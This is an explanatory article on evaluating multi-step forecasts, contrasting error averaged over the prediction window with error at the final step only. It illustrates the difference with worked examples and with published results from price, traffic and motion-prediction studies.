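# Scoring multi-step forecasts: the whole prediction window or only the final step

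## What are the two ways to score a multi-step forecast?

A multi-step forecast predicts the value of one quantity in each of several coming periods. A shop may forecast its sales for each of the next five weeks, or a driver-assistance system may forecast a pedestrian's position in each of the next few dozen video frames. Once the true values are known, the forecaster can average the errors over all the periods or use only the error in the last one. Both methods are common. The choice between them can change which of two forecasters scores better and whether a forecast is judged to have got the trend right.

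### A five-week example

The forecast origin is the last data point the forecaster may use, and forecasting begins from there (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*). The steps are the periods after the origin, numbered from h = 1 to h = H, and together they form the prediction window. The signed error at a step is the true value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The absolute error is the size of that difference, ignoring its sign.

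The absolute percentage error (APE) is the absolute error divided by the absolute true value at the same step. In *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) prefer percentages because dividing removes the units, which lets them compare errors on a 300-złoty phone with errors on a 6,000-złoty laptop. Dividing also makes the measure fail when true values are close to zero. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is an average of APEs, but the name doesn't specify which APEs to include.

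Suppose a shop sold 90 units last week and forecast the next five weeks as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sales | 100 | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| Forecast | 102 | 114 | 120 | 133 | 138 |
| Signed error | −2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| APE | 2% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 8% |

The window average is the mean of the five APEs, 4.8%. The final-step score is the APE at step 5 alone, 8%. In units sold, the two scores are 6.4 and 12.

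Neither score means much without a baseline. The usual minimum is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value at every step. Here it would predict 90 for all five weeks, with an average absolute error of 37 units and a final error of 60, so the shop's forecast easily beats it on both scores. But Hewamalage and colleagues point out that, in theory, no method can beat the naive forecast on a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise.

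### The weight of the last step

Let L<sub>h</sub> stand for the error at step h, in whatever measure the forecaster has chosen. Then

$$\text{window average}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}L_h \qquad\qquad \text{final-step score}=L_H$$

Buczyński and colleagues describe two separate protocols that start from the same full run of predictions. One averages the scores from every step, while the other scores only the final prediction.

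The window average gives the last step a weight of 1/H. If the APE of the shop's final forecast had been 18% instead of 8%, the final-step score would have risen by ten percentage points and the window average by two. The same ten-point increase on the last day would raise the average by a third of a point over a 30-day window and by less than 0.03 of a point over 365 days. The final-step score gives all the earlier steps a weight of zero, so the shop's forecasts for the first four weeks could have been off by any amount and the score would still have been 8%.

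The last step has a fifth of the weight in the shop's window average, but it contributes 1.6 of the 4.8 points, a third of the total, because its error is the largest. When errors grow along the window, the late steps each make up more than 1/H of the average.

Both scores are weighted sums of the same step errors, and other weights are possible. Hewamalage and colleagues mention weighting the steps as an ordinary option when summarising errors across the window.

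### More averaging, over series and origins

Forecasting one series from one origin gives only weak evidence, so researchers forecast many series. For each series, they usually move the origin forward by a fixed number of periods, forecast again, and continue to the end of the data. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of an online marketplace, calls this rolling-origin design the standard way to test forecasts on data that the model has not seen, and uses up to eight origins for each buyer. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), on retail forecasting, describes how researchers finally average the accuracy measures over all the repetitions.

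With N series and K origins for each, the two scores become

$$W(H)=\frac{1}{NKH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}L_{i,k,h} \qquad\qquad F(H)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{i,k,H}$$

W is the window average and F is the final-step score. F is now also an average, over series and origins but not over steps, so a paper can correctly call either one "MAPE". The label is complete only if it specifies which steps, series and origins were used.

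The order of averaging affects the result only when series have different numbers of origins or when an average is something other than a plain mean, such as a median. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a researcher may summarise the steps first or last, and may use different kinds of average across steps and across series.

Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) argue in *ModelRadar* that averaging scores over steps, horizons and series can hide differences that matter. They compared 24 forecasting methods. The best one overall, a neural network named NHITS, beat the classical methods only when it had to forecast several steps ahead, which the overall score did not show.

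### What "error at horizon 30" can mean

Forecasters use "horizon" both for the length of the window and for a single step in it, so "error at horizon 30" may mean the error at step 30 or the average error over steps 1 to 30.

In the second-hand electronics study, Buczyński and colleagues forecast daily prices on Polish marketplaces and report one set of results for the whole window and another for its last day, with the same horizon labels in both. At horizon 30, the naive forecast has a MAPE of 3.53% over the whole window and 5.80% on the last day. The naive forecast has nothing to tune, so the gap comes from the scoring alone. At horizon 1, both sets give 0.72% because the window has only one step.

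If the error grows in proportion to the step, the final-step score is 2H/(H + 1) times the window average. That ratio is 1.94 for a 30-step window and approaches 2 as the window gets longer. A reader who mistakes one score for the other may think a method is nearly twice as good, or twice as bad, as it is.

The last step does not always have the largest error, however. *PSO-MISMO Modeling Strategy for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Prediction* (Bao, Xiong and Hu, 2013) defines MAPE at step h as an average over series at that step alone, and prints single-step columns beside columns headed "Average 1-h". One of the methods it tests predicts a single step and feeds the result back in to predict the next. On simulated chaotic series, this method's MAPE was 51.41% at step 18, above its 46.18% average over steps 1 to 18. At step 12 it was 35.21%, below its 43.18% average over steps 1 to 12. It is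 therefore unsafe to guess which score a table contains from the size of its numbers.

The table has both kinds of column, so a reader can check the labels. The errors at steps 1, 2 and 3 were 47.89%, 39.94% and 39.41%, and their mean is 42.41%, the figure listed under "Average 1-3".

Practice elsewhere varies. *Disentangling Heterogeneous Traffic Dynamics for Multi-Step Traffic Forecasting via Adaptive Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports separate scores for traffic 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead, and an average over all twelve five-minute steps. For one baseline in a Californian county, the mean absolute error was 24.18 at the 60-minute step and 18.26 averaged over all twelve.

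*DeformTime* (Shu and Lampos, 2024) uses H for the number of steps ahead, as many other papers do, but in its main results it scores only the value at step H. An appendix adds the errors over the entire output sequence. The influenza results also have columns headed "Average", which give the average over four flu seasons. For example, the naive forecast's average error of 0.68 at horizon 28, for one region of the United States, is the final-step error averaged over those seasons.

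In a paper on predicting vehicle paths, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025, *AI²-Active Safety*) define root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) over all future frames. They report results in rows for horizons of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 frames. By the formula, the 50-frame row should cover frames 1 to 50, but its label could equally mean frame 50 alone.

### The same pair in motion prediction

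Researchers who predict the movement of people and vehicles have given the two scores separate names, which removes most of this confusion. The forecast at each step is now a position on a plane, and the error is the straight-line distance between the predicted position p̂<sub>h</sub> and the true position p<sub>h</sub>. For a single path, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

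$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \hat p_h-p_h\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_H-p_H\rVert_2$$

ADE averages the error over the whole prediction window, and FDE measures it only at the final step. Wu and colleagues also average both over all the vehicles in the test. Both scores use distance, which has no sign, like an absolute error, so a prediction five metres ahead of the car scores the same as one five metres behind it.

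Papers in this field often report ADE and FDE as a pair. *Diffusion²* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicts pedestrians' paths from only two observed frames and reports an ADE/FDE of 0.19/0.33 metres, averaged over five scenes. In one test by Wu and colleagues, which assumed that a vehicle would hold its latest acceleration and rate of turn, ADE was 1.00 metres and FDE was 2.20 metres. If errors grew in proportion to time over the 50 future frames, FDE would be 1.96 times ADE. The measured ratio is about 2.2, so the errors grew somewhat faster than in proportion to time.

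Many of these models produce several possible paths, and researchers score only the most accurate one. Luo and colleagues generate 20 paths and report the smallest error among them, following earlier work. Wu and colleagues pick the path with the smallest total error over the window and compute FDE on that same path. Both methods use the true outcome to choose the path, which is impossible when the forecast is made, so these figures are not comparable with the error of a single forecast.

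### Level, trend and shape

A forecast can go wrong in different ways along its path. Suppose we have three forecasts of a series whose true values are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140.

| Kind of error | Forecast | Signed errors | Window average | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 96, 106, 116, 126, 136 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trend | 100, 108, 116, 124, 132 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Shape | 100, 105, 130, 125, 140 | 0, 5, −10, 5, 0 | 4 | 0 |

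A level error has roughly the same size and sign across the window, because the forecast rises at the right rate but starts too high or too low. A trend error comes from a wrong slope or direction, so the signed error changes systematically from step to step. In the table, the forecast rises by 8 per step instead of 10. With a shape error, the overall height and slope are right, but the forecast follows the wrong pattern between the ends. In the table, it has a spike in the middle that the actual values don't have.

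The window average is 4 in all three cases, but the final-step score is different for each. However, the final-step score would also be 8 for a forecast that had exactly the right slope but was 8 too low at every step, and it is zero for the forecast with the false spike.

Real forecasts mix the three. A straight line fitted to the shop's signed errors of −2, 6, 5, 7 and 12 rises by 2.9 units a week. The same fit gives a rise of 12 units a week for true sales and 9.1 for the forecast. The shop had the direction right but the slope almost a quarter too low, and neither the window average of 4.8% nor the final-step score of 8% shows this.

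## What can each score miss about a trend?

The shop's forecast rose almost a quarter too slowly, and neither score showed it. Both scores can also miss much larger trend errors. A forecast can fall while the true values rise and still have no error at the final step. Another can be completely wrong in the last period and still have an acceptable average error. Small invented series are enough to show both failures, because the failures result from how the scores are calculated and not from any particular data set.

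### A forecast that crosses the true path

Suppose a series is 100 at the forecast origin and then rises by 4 at every step. The forecaster expects it to jump to 136 and then fall by 4 at every step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 |
| Forecast | 136 | 132 | 128 | 124 | 120 |
| Signed error | −32 | −24 | −16 | −8 | 0 |
| APE | 30.8% | 22.2% | 14.3% | 6.9% | 0% |

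The final-step score is 0% and the window average is 14.8%. The two slopes are exact opposites, and the final-step score is perfect only because the window ends at step 5, where the paths happen to meet. If both paths continued in the same way, the error would be 6.5% at step 6 and 12.5% at step 7.

The naive forecast of 100 has a window average of 10.5% and a final-step score of 16.7%. It misses the rise but doesn't predict a fall. It ranks ahead of the crossing forecast on the window average but far behind it on the final-step score.

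Such an exact crossing is most plausible in short windows, with small slope errors, or with methods that do not start from the latest value. If both paths are straight and their slopes differ by b per step, they can meet at step H only if they are b(H − 1) apart at step 1. In this example, that gap is 8 × 4 = 32. Over 30 steps, the same slope error would require a first miss of 8 × 29 = 232, which is hard to imagine from a forecaster who knows that the last value was 100. When a forecast starts from the right value and the true path is straight, a wrong slope produces its largest error at the last step, so the mistake affects the final-step score more than the window average.

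Even then, the final-step score doesn't show whether the forecast had the right direction. Suppose the series is at 100 at the origin and 104 at the final step. A forecast of a fall to 98 is wrong by 5.8%, and a forecast of a rise to 111 is wrong by 6.7%. The forecast of a fall gets the better score, even though the series rose. Checking the direction means comparing the predicted and actual final values with the value at the origin, which neither score uses.

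### A dip that ends before the window does

If the true path bends, a forecast's errors may not show up in the final-step score, even without a large first miss. In the next example, the series again starts at 100, dips to 80, and returns to 100 by step 5. The naive forecast stays at 100, while a second forecaster predicts the dip but ends slightly too high.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Window average | Final step |
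|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 100 | | |
| Naive forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.4% | 0% |
| Second forecast | 92 | 83 | 82 | 93 | 105 | 3.4% | 5% |

The naive forecast predicts no change, yet it scores better than the second forecast on the final step, with no error at all. Averaged over the whole window, the second forecast's error is about a quarter of the naive forecast's. A shop that ordered stock using the naive forecast would have bought 25% too much in both the second and third weeks.

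Regular cycles produce the same effect whenever the window covers a whole number of them. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, list 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps as typical window lengths in long-term forecasting research. On hourly data, these are 4, 8, 14 and 30 full days. The last step then always falls at the same hour of the day as the forecast origin, so the naive forecast gets the daily cycle right at that step without modelling it. Moving the origin doesn't help, because the last step moves with it. The window average also covers the other 23 hours of the day, so it includes the errors from missing the cycle.

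### A divergence at the end

The window average can also hide a large error at the final step. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 at every step, and the true values are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 150. The final-step score is 33.3%, but the window average is only 6.7%. A second forecaster who was wrong by 7% at every step would have a slightly worse window average, despite being much closer to the final value.

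An average error of W over a window of H steps allows an error of up to H × W at any one step. An average of 5% over 30 steps could hide a final error of 150%. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about pairs of models. If two models each have an average absolute error below the same limit, their forecasts for a single step can still differ by up to 2H times that limit. This maximum grows in proportion to H, or to the square root of H if the average uses squared errors. Two models reach it only if all their error falls in one step.

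Shu and Lampos favour scoring the last step alone mainly because of dilution. Early steps are easier to forecast, they argue, so an average over all steps can favour a model that is very accurate early on and very inaccurate at the step that matters. They blame this averaging for the good earlier results of DLinear, a simple linear model that came last in their own tests. They also think most forecasting tasks, if not all, require accuracy at the target step. This is a good argument for a user who needs only the value at step H. It is a weaker argument for testing the trend this way, because the crossing forecast and the naive forecast of the dip would both pass.

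A better argument for giving late steps a special role in judging trends is that slope errors grow with the horizon. An error of half a unit per step is only half a unit at step 1, where ordinary noise can easily hide it, but it is 200 units at step 400. Hewamalage and colleagues compare forecasts one and 400 steps ahead. Short-term movements may dominate the near forecast but be irrelevant to the far one, where trend and seasonality may matter most.

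Averaging dilutes a late error but does not remove it. In the late-divergence example, the average is small, but all of it comes from the last step. If two forecasters were equally good at the first four steps, the window average and the final-step score would rank them in the same order. Averaging reverses the order only when the forecaster with the worse ending has made up for it earlier. Late errors can even have too much influence on the average. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), a guide to scoring forecasts of disease outbreaks, warns that scores at long horizons often vary more and can dominate the average. The problem is worst for cumulative counts of cases or deaths, where errors build up over time. The guide recommends also looking at the average score for each horizon separately.

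### The window average ignores the order of the steps

The window average is a sum divided by H, so reordering the steps doesn't change it, as long as each forecast stays paired with its true value. Here are the five pairs from the crossing example in a different order.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 116 | 104 | 112 | 120 | 108 |
| Forecast | 124 | 136 | 128 | 120 | 132 |
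| APE | 6.9% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 0% | 22.2% |

The window average is still 14.8%, as it would be for any of the 120 possible orders. But straight lines fitted to the true values and to the forecasts are now both flat, so the forecast no longer has any trend error. The final-step score has changed from 0% to 22.2% only because a different pair is now last.

A forecast that is always 14.8% too high has the same average error. For true values of 104 to 120, it predicts 119.4, 124.0, 128.6, 133.2 and 137.8. These rise by 4.6 per step instead of 4, so the trend is nearly right. The average measures only the size of the errors, so a manager who sees only "14.8%" cannot tell this forecast from one that fell while the series rose. Both also have a worse average than the naive forecast's 10.5%, so the window average ranks a forecast with no trend above one whose trend is almost correct.

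The final-step score ignores the first H − 1 steps, so their order doesn't affect it either. Both scores lose further information when researchers average them over many forecast origins. Albini and colleagues show that swapping errors at the same step between origins doesn't affect any measure that treats the steps separately. Suppose one forecast is too low at both ends of its window and another is too high at both ends. Swapping their last errors turns two level errors into two trend errors, but the average at every step stays the same. Weighting the steps differently therefore can't detect the change, and only a path-aware score can.

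To find out how much this matters for real models, Albini and colleagues trained neural networks of 19 designs on 11 data sets. On each data set, they kept every model whose average absolute error on validation data, scaled by the error of a naive forecast, was within 5% of the best. They then compared these models' forecasts on new data. For one week of Bitcoin prices, 75 of 173 models predicted a rise and 98 predicted a fall. For one day of Spanish electricity prices, all 208 models predicted the same pattern within the day, but 98 predicted a higher price after 24 hours and 110 a lower one.

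These two illustrations each come from a single forecast origin, and the models were nearly tied on average over the validation data but may not have been in that week or on that day. Bitcoin forecasts also disagree easily, since small differences between nearly flat forecasts can change the predicted direction. For stronger evidence, the researchers took every pair of models at every origin and compared the average gap between the two forecasts with the share of steps on which they moved in opposite directions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all cases in the same order, averaged between 0.09 and 0.26 over the data sets, depending on whether they compared forecasts, errors or successive revisions. The size of the gap was therefore a poor guide to disagreement about direction. However, their measure of that disagreement counts every small move from one step to the next,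 so much of it may concern short-term fluctuations and not the trend.

Because of the same weakness, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto object to researchers ranking models by tiny differences in averaged errors. They ask what has really improved when the mean squared error falls by 0.003. A model that deliberately smooths over a few outliers may describe the trend better than one that follows the noise and still score worse. They recommend examining individual windows and checking whether forecasts preserve the trend, alongside the usual averages. Their argument is about research practice, and they do not measure how often the rankings of published models would change.

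### What the two scores reveal together

A reader who has both scores can divide one by the other and learn something about how the error grows. Suppose the APE at step h is c·h<sup>p</sup>, where c sets the size of the error and p sets how quickly it grows. Dividing the window average W by the final-step score F removes c:

$$\frac{W}{F}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{h}{H}\right)^{p}\;\longrightarrow\;\int_0^1 x^p\,dx=\frac{1}{p+1}\qquad\text{as } H\to\infty$$

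This result follows from an assumed pattern of growth and is not an empirical law. For linear growth (p = 1), the exact ratio is (H + 1)/(2H). The table gives the ratio for several patterns.

| Growth of the APE | 5 steps | 30 steps | Very long window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (p = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root (p = 1/2) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2/3 |
| Linear (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1/2 |
| Quadratic (p = 2) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1/3 |
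| Zero until the last step | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |

APE stays constant when a forecast is too high by the same percentage throughout. It typically grows with the square root of the horizon for a naive forecast on a random walk, because the error after h steps is the sum of h independent shocks, and the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of h. APE grows linearly when the forecast starts from the right value but has the wrong slope, at least while the true values in the denominator change little. The 30-day naive forecasts of second-hand prices have a ratio of 0.61, between the ratios for square-root and linear growth.

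What the ratio implies about error growth depends on the length of the window. The shop's two scores have a ratio of 0.60, which is exactly the value for linear growth over five steps. A reader who used the limit 1/(p + 1) would get p = 0.67 and conclude that the error grew more slowly than linearly.

The ratio of the average error over the window to the error at the final step also depends on the error measure. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (Krupakar and Kandappan, 2025) reports tests on data from an electricity transformer. For most of the models, the mean squared error rose roughly in proportion to the step. The exceptions were two neural networks, xLSTM and Triformer. If the squared error grows linearly, the typical absolute error grows only with the square root of the step, so the same forecasts would have a ratio near 1/2 in squared errors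 and near 2/3 in absolute errors. Readers therefore need to know the error measure before they can take a ratio of 1/2 as a sign of a wrong slope.

A ratio above 1 means that the average error was larger than the final one, so at least one earlier step had a larger error than the last. The crossing forecast and the naive forecast of the dip are extreme cases because their final errors are zero, which leaves the ratio with no finite value. Ratios above 1 can also arise when the first true values are very small, which inflates their percentage errors, or when the forecast for the last step is accurate by chance. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, a single series with a single origin gives only one forecast for each step. Chance at step H can therefore change the ratio considerably.

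The most serious limit is that neither score shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. Suppose a series stays at 100 and has two forecasts.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Window average | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 98 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 6% | 10% |
| Growing swings | 98 | 104 | 94 | 108 | 90 | 6% | 10% |

The two forecasts have the same APE at every step, and so the same ratio of 0.60. One predicts a decline that never happens, and the other swings more and more widely around the true value. With many series, the ratio can also be the same whether all of the forecasts rise too slowly or half rise too quickly and half too slowly. A ratio near the linear value is a reason to check the signed errors for a trend error, but it cannot establish one.

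### Splitting the error into level, trend and residual

Signed errors allow a more direct test. Let e<sub>h</sub> be the signed error at step h, with mean ē over the window. Fit a straight line to the errors by least squares, and call its slope b. Each error is then the sum of the mean, a part that lies on the sloping line, and a remainder r<sub>h</sub>:

$$e_h=\bar e+b\left(h-\frac{H+1}{2}\right)+r_h$$

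Squaring both sides and averaging over the window gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h^2}_{\text{mean squared error}}=\underbrace{\bar e^{\,2}}_{\text{level}}+\underbrace{b^2\,\frac{H^2-1}{12}}_{\text{trend}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h^2}_{\text{residual}}$$

The products between the three parts disappear because the remainders of a least-squares line add up to zero and have no slope. The factor (H² − 1)/12 is the variance of the step numbers 1 to H, which is 2 for five steps and about 75 for thirty. The identity is exact for any list of signed errors, in units or in percentages.

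In the crossing example, the mean error is −16 and the errors rise by 8 per step. The level term is 16² = 256, the trend term is 8² × 2 = 128, and the remainder is 0. The sum is 384, the mean square of the errors −32, −24, −16, −8 and 0. The same calculation for the other examples gives the following.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Level | Trend | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 384 | 256 | 128 | 0 |
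| Crossing, steps reordered | 384 | 256 | 0 | 128 |
| Naive forecast of the dip | 200 | 144 | 18 | 38 |
| Late divergence | 500 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| The shop's five weeks | 51.6 | 31.4 | 16.8 | 3.4 |

The split separates the crossing forecast from its reordered version, which the window average could not do. It also shows that the naive forecast of the dip failed mainly because it was too high overall. That forecast's trend term is small because a straight line through the dip rises by only 3 per step.

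The slope b is the slope of the true values minus the slope of the forecasts, since both come from the same least-squares formula. For the crossing forecast, b = 4 − (−4) = 8. It would also be 8 if the true values rose by 10 per step and the forecasts by 2, though both rise. To check whether the forecast got the direction right, a reader has to fit separate lines to the true values and the forecasts.

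The name "level" can also be misleading. The level term uses the average error over the window, and a forecast that starts correctly but has the wrong slope is also wrong on average. For example, the steadily falling forecast of the flat series has errors of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Its only fault is its slope, yet its mean squared error of 44 splits into 36 for level and 8 for trend, so the trend term is less than a fifth of the total. In a very long window, that share would approach one quarter. The trend term therefore does not measure how much of the error a better slope would have removed. The value of b is more useful for that, together with the height of the fitted line at the forecast origin, which is zero in this example.

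A straight line also describes many series only crudely. In the late-divergence example, the trend term is 200 out of 500, although the series was flat for four steps and then jumped. If a series falls and then rises symmetrically within the window, the trend term for a flat forecast is zero.

Chance can also produce a trend term, because a line fitted to the errors almost always has some slope. If the signed errors were independent noise around zero, the trend term would still make up a fifth of the expected mean squared error in a five-step window and a thirtieth in a 30-step window. Errors that accumulate are much easier to mistake for a wrong trend. A random walk has no trend to predict, but in a long window the naive forecast's expected squared error would be about 67% level, 20% trend and 13% residual. A forecast whose only error is a wrong slope from the right starting value gives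 75% level, 25% trend and no residual, which is hard to distinguish from the random-walk case on a single path.

Repeating the forecast from many origins helps to distinguish a missed trend from a random walk. On a random walk, the fitted slopes are positive about as often as they are negative, and their average tends towards zero. A forecaster who keeps missing a real trend gets slopes with mostly the same sign. The mean of the slope b over the origins can therefore reveal a persistent error, but the mean of b² can't, because it is large in both cases. The number of origins needed depends on how much their windows overlap.

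Buczyński and colleagues used signed errors in this way to explain why their forecasts of second-hand prices became so poor at long horizons. They averaged the residuals over the rolling forecast windows for the best and worst models. For N-BEATS and NHITS, the two neural networks with the best overall results, the residuals were close to zero at 1 to 7 days and became increasingly negative at 90 to 365 days. For LSTM and TCN, two older kinds of network, they were strongly positive from 30 days onwards. The researchers conclude that the errors at long horizons came mainly from underestimating how quickly the devices lose value. MAPE could not have shown this, whether calculated over the whole window or only on the last day.

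However, the signs of the residuals in this account are inconsistent. If all four models underestimated depreciation, their forecasts were too high and their residuals should have the same sign. The conclusion is better supported for LSTM and TCN, because the researchers also describe those models' one-year forecasts as flat or strongly diverging while prices fell. For N-BEATS and NHITS, it depends on whether a negative residual means that the forecast was too high or too low. The average signed error at each horizon, with its sign defined, would resolve this.

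## What happens to rankings when the same forecasts are scored both ways?

Invented series can show that the two scores can rank forecasters differently, but not how often this happens with real forecasters. Two sets of published results can be used to check. Buczyński and colleagues scored eleven methods both ways on the same price forecasts. In research on self-driving cars, different groups report the two scores under the same column headings, and some have compared one planner's average error with another planner's error at a single moment.

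### Eleven methods forecasting second-hand prices

Buczyński and colleagues collected about 11.8 million listings from Polish marketplaces between January 2022 and March 2025. They sorted them into 357 products, including 229 smartphones and 127 laptops. Each product's daily price is the mean price of that day's listings, smoothed by averaging over the latest 30 days.

The naive forecast is the simplest of the eleven methods. Three others are statistical. ARIMA predicts from a weighted sum of past changes and past errors, ETS (exponential smoothing) keeps updating its estimates of the level and trend, and Theta averages a fitted straight line with a smoothed forecast. The other seven are neural networks: N-BEATS, NHITS, LSTM, TCN, and the transformer-based models TFT, PatchTST and Informer.

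The researchers forecast 1, 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead and evaluated the results under three protocols. Protocols 1 and 2 score the same forecasts, made with a separate model for each horizon. Protocol 1 averages the score over the whole window, and Protocol 2 uses only the final step. For Protocol 3, the researchers trained each method once, to forecast 365 days ahead, and scored individual days of that forecast to test whether one model could replace the separate ones.

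At 365 days, the first two protocols give the following MAPEs, averaged over products and forecast origins.

| Method | Window average | Rank | Final step | Rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 8.5% | 1 | 12.7% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Theta | 14.9% | 2 | 28.2% | 2 | 0.53 |
| ETS | 16.2% | 3 | 30.3% | 7 | 0.53 |
| TFT | 17.5% | 4= | 29.9% | 4= | 0.59 |
| Naive | 17.5% | 4= | 29.9% | 4= | 0.59 |
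| NHITS | 17.6% | 6 | 29.7% | 3 | 0.59 |
| PatchTST | 17.9% | 8 | 30.2% | 6 | 0.59 |
| Informer | 18.1% | 9 | 30.5% | 8 | 0.59 |
| TCN | 37.3% | 11 | 50.5% | 11 | 0.74 |

ARIMA and LSTM are missing from the table. ARIMA ranks seventh on the window average and ninth on the final step, and LSTM ranks tenth on both, just ahead of TCN. The first two places and the last two are the same under both scores. ETS drops from third on the window average to seventh on the final step, and NHITS rises from sixth to third.

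These changes in rank reflect small differences in error. Only eight of the 55 pairs of methods change order, and in all eight the window averages differ by at most 1.7 percentage points. ETS beats NHITS by 1.4 points over the whole window and loses to it by 0.7 points on the last day. The largest change of rank at any horizon comes at seven days, where Informer is ninth on the window average and first on the final step. Its final-step error is 2.32%, only 0.05 points below the naive forecast's 2.37%.

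At 180 days, NHITS and N-BEATS swap first and second place, with less than a tenth of a point between them on either score. Theta moves from fifth to third.

### Where ETS and NHITS change places

Protocol 3 shows how the order changed. Its day-365 results match those of Protocol 2, so its other columns describe earlier points in the same year-long forecasts.

| Method | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 365 |
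|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.7% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Theta | 0.7% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| ETS | 0.7% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| Naive | 0.7% | 7.3% | 11.9% | 15.9% | 29.9% |
| NHITS | 1.4% | 7.3% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 29.7% |
| TCN | 20.0% | 25.0% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 50.5% |

ETS is ahead of NHITS on days 1, 30, 90 and 180, and behind it only on day 365. The earlier lead counts toward the window average but not the final-step score. The six days scored under Protocol 3 (the five in the table and day 7) are enough to approximate the window average. Joining ETS's errors on those days with straight lines gives a mean within 0.2 points of the reported 16.2%.

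From day 30 onwards, NHITS has almost the same errors as the naive forecast, which suggests that the year-long NHITS model predicted very little depreciation. TFT matches the naive forecast even more closely, with the same MAPE on all six scored days. NHITS therefore rose from sixth to third within a group of methods that did no better than repeating the last price, so its rise is little evidence of which of them modelled the market best.

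The ratio of the two scores suggests how the error grows, and these single-day errors provide a check. Over 365 days, linear growth gives a ratio of 0.50 and square-root growth gives 0.67. Theta's ratio of 0.53 is close to the linear value, and its error roughly doubles between day 180 and day 365, from 14.0% to 28.2%, as it would under linear growth. The naive forecast's ratio of 0.59 is between the two values.

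N-BEATS has a ratio of 0.67, the value for square-root growth, but its errors don't follow that curve. A square-root curve that ends at 12.7% would be at 3.6% on day 30, but N-BEATS was already off by 6.3% that day. Its error then rose slowly until day 180 and faster afterwards. TCN's high ratio has a different cause. Its year-long model was off by 20% on the first day, so a large part of its error was there from the start.

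### Missed depreciation shows up most at the end

The naive forecast holds the price constant, but used electronics lose value. If a phone's price falls from 1,000 to 770 złoty over the year, the forecast is 230 złoty too high, which is 29.9% of the true price. An average fall of about 23% would therefore produce the naive forecast's final-step score of 29.9%. Its window average is lower, at 17.5%, because it includes the smaller errors from the early weeks, when the price had hardly moved.

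N-BEATS did best at following the decline, and at long horizons the final-step score separates it more clearly from the naive forecast.

| Horizon | N-BEATS below naive, window average | N-BEATS below naive, final step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 11% |
| 90 days | 17% | 20% |
| 180 days | 28% | 48% |
| 365 days | 51% | 57% |

The choice of score also changes the study's main finding. Buczyński and colleagues report that N-BEATS cut the error of 365-day forecasts by 43% compared with Theta, the best statistical method. That figure is based on the average error over the whole window. On the last day alone, the reduction is 55%.

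Averaging the error over the whole window worked better than scoring only the final step for the invented dip, which ended before the window did. But these results show that when prices keep falling from a known starting point, averaging dilutes the error from ignoring the trend.

The percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat. As prices fall, the denominator shrinks, so an error of 200 złoty is a larger percentage on day 365 than on day 1. Root mean square error, measured in złoty, does not have this problem. For the naive forecast it was 722 over the window and 1,101 on the last day, a ratio of 0.66 instead of the 0.59 for percentage errors. The final-day error is still much larger than the error over the window.

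Measuring errors in złoty instead of percentages also changes the ranking. Theta ranks second on MAPE under both protocols, but its root mean square error is higher than the naive forecast's both over the window (754 against 722) and on the last day (1,186 against 1,101). Squaring the errors gives most weight to large ones, which in złoty tend to come from expensive products.

In their discussion, the researchers conclude instead that the neural networks' advantage diminishes when only the last day counts, citing the rise in NHITS's error from 17.6% to 29.7%. But the naive forecast's error rises from 17.5% to 29.9%, so NHITS did not get worse relative to the baseline. Nearly every method has a larger error at the end of a long window than on average across it, so readers can tell whether a method has become relatively worse only by comparing it with other methods under the same score.

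### How a year-long test fits into nine months

The researchers state that training ended on 30 June 2024 for all models and horizons, and that the test period began the next day. The data end on 31 March 2025, so the test period is 274 days long, which is enough for a 180-day forecast but 91 days too short for a 365-day one.

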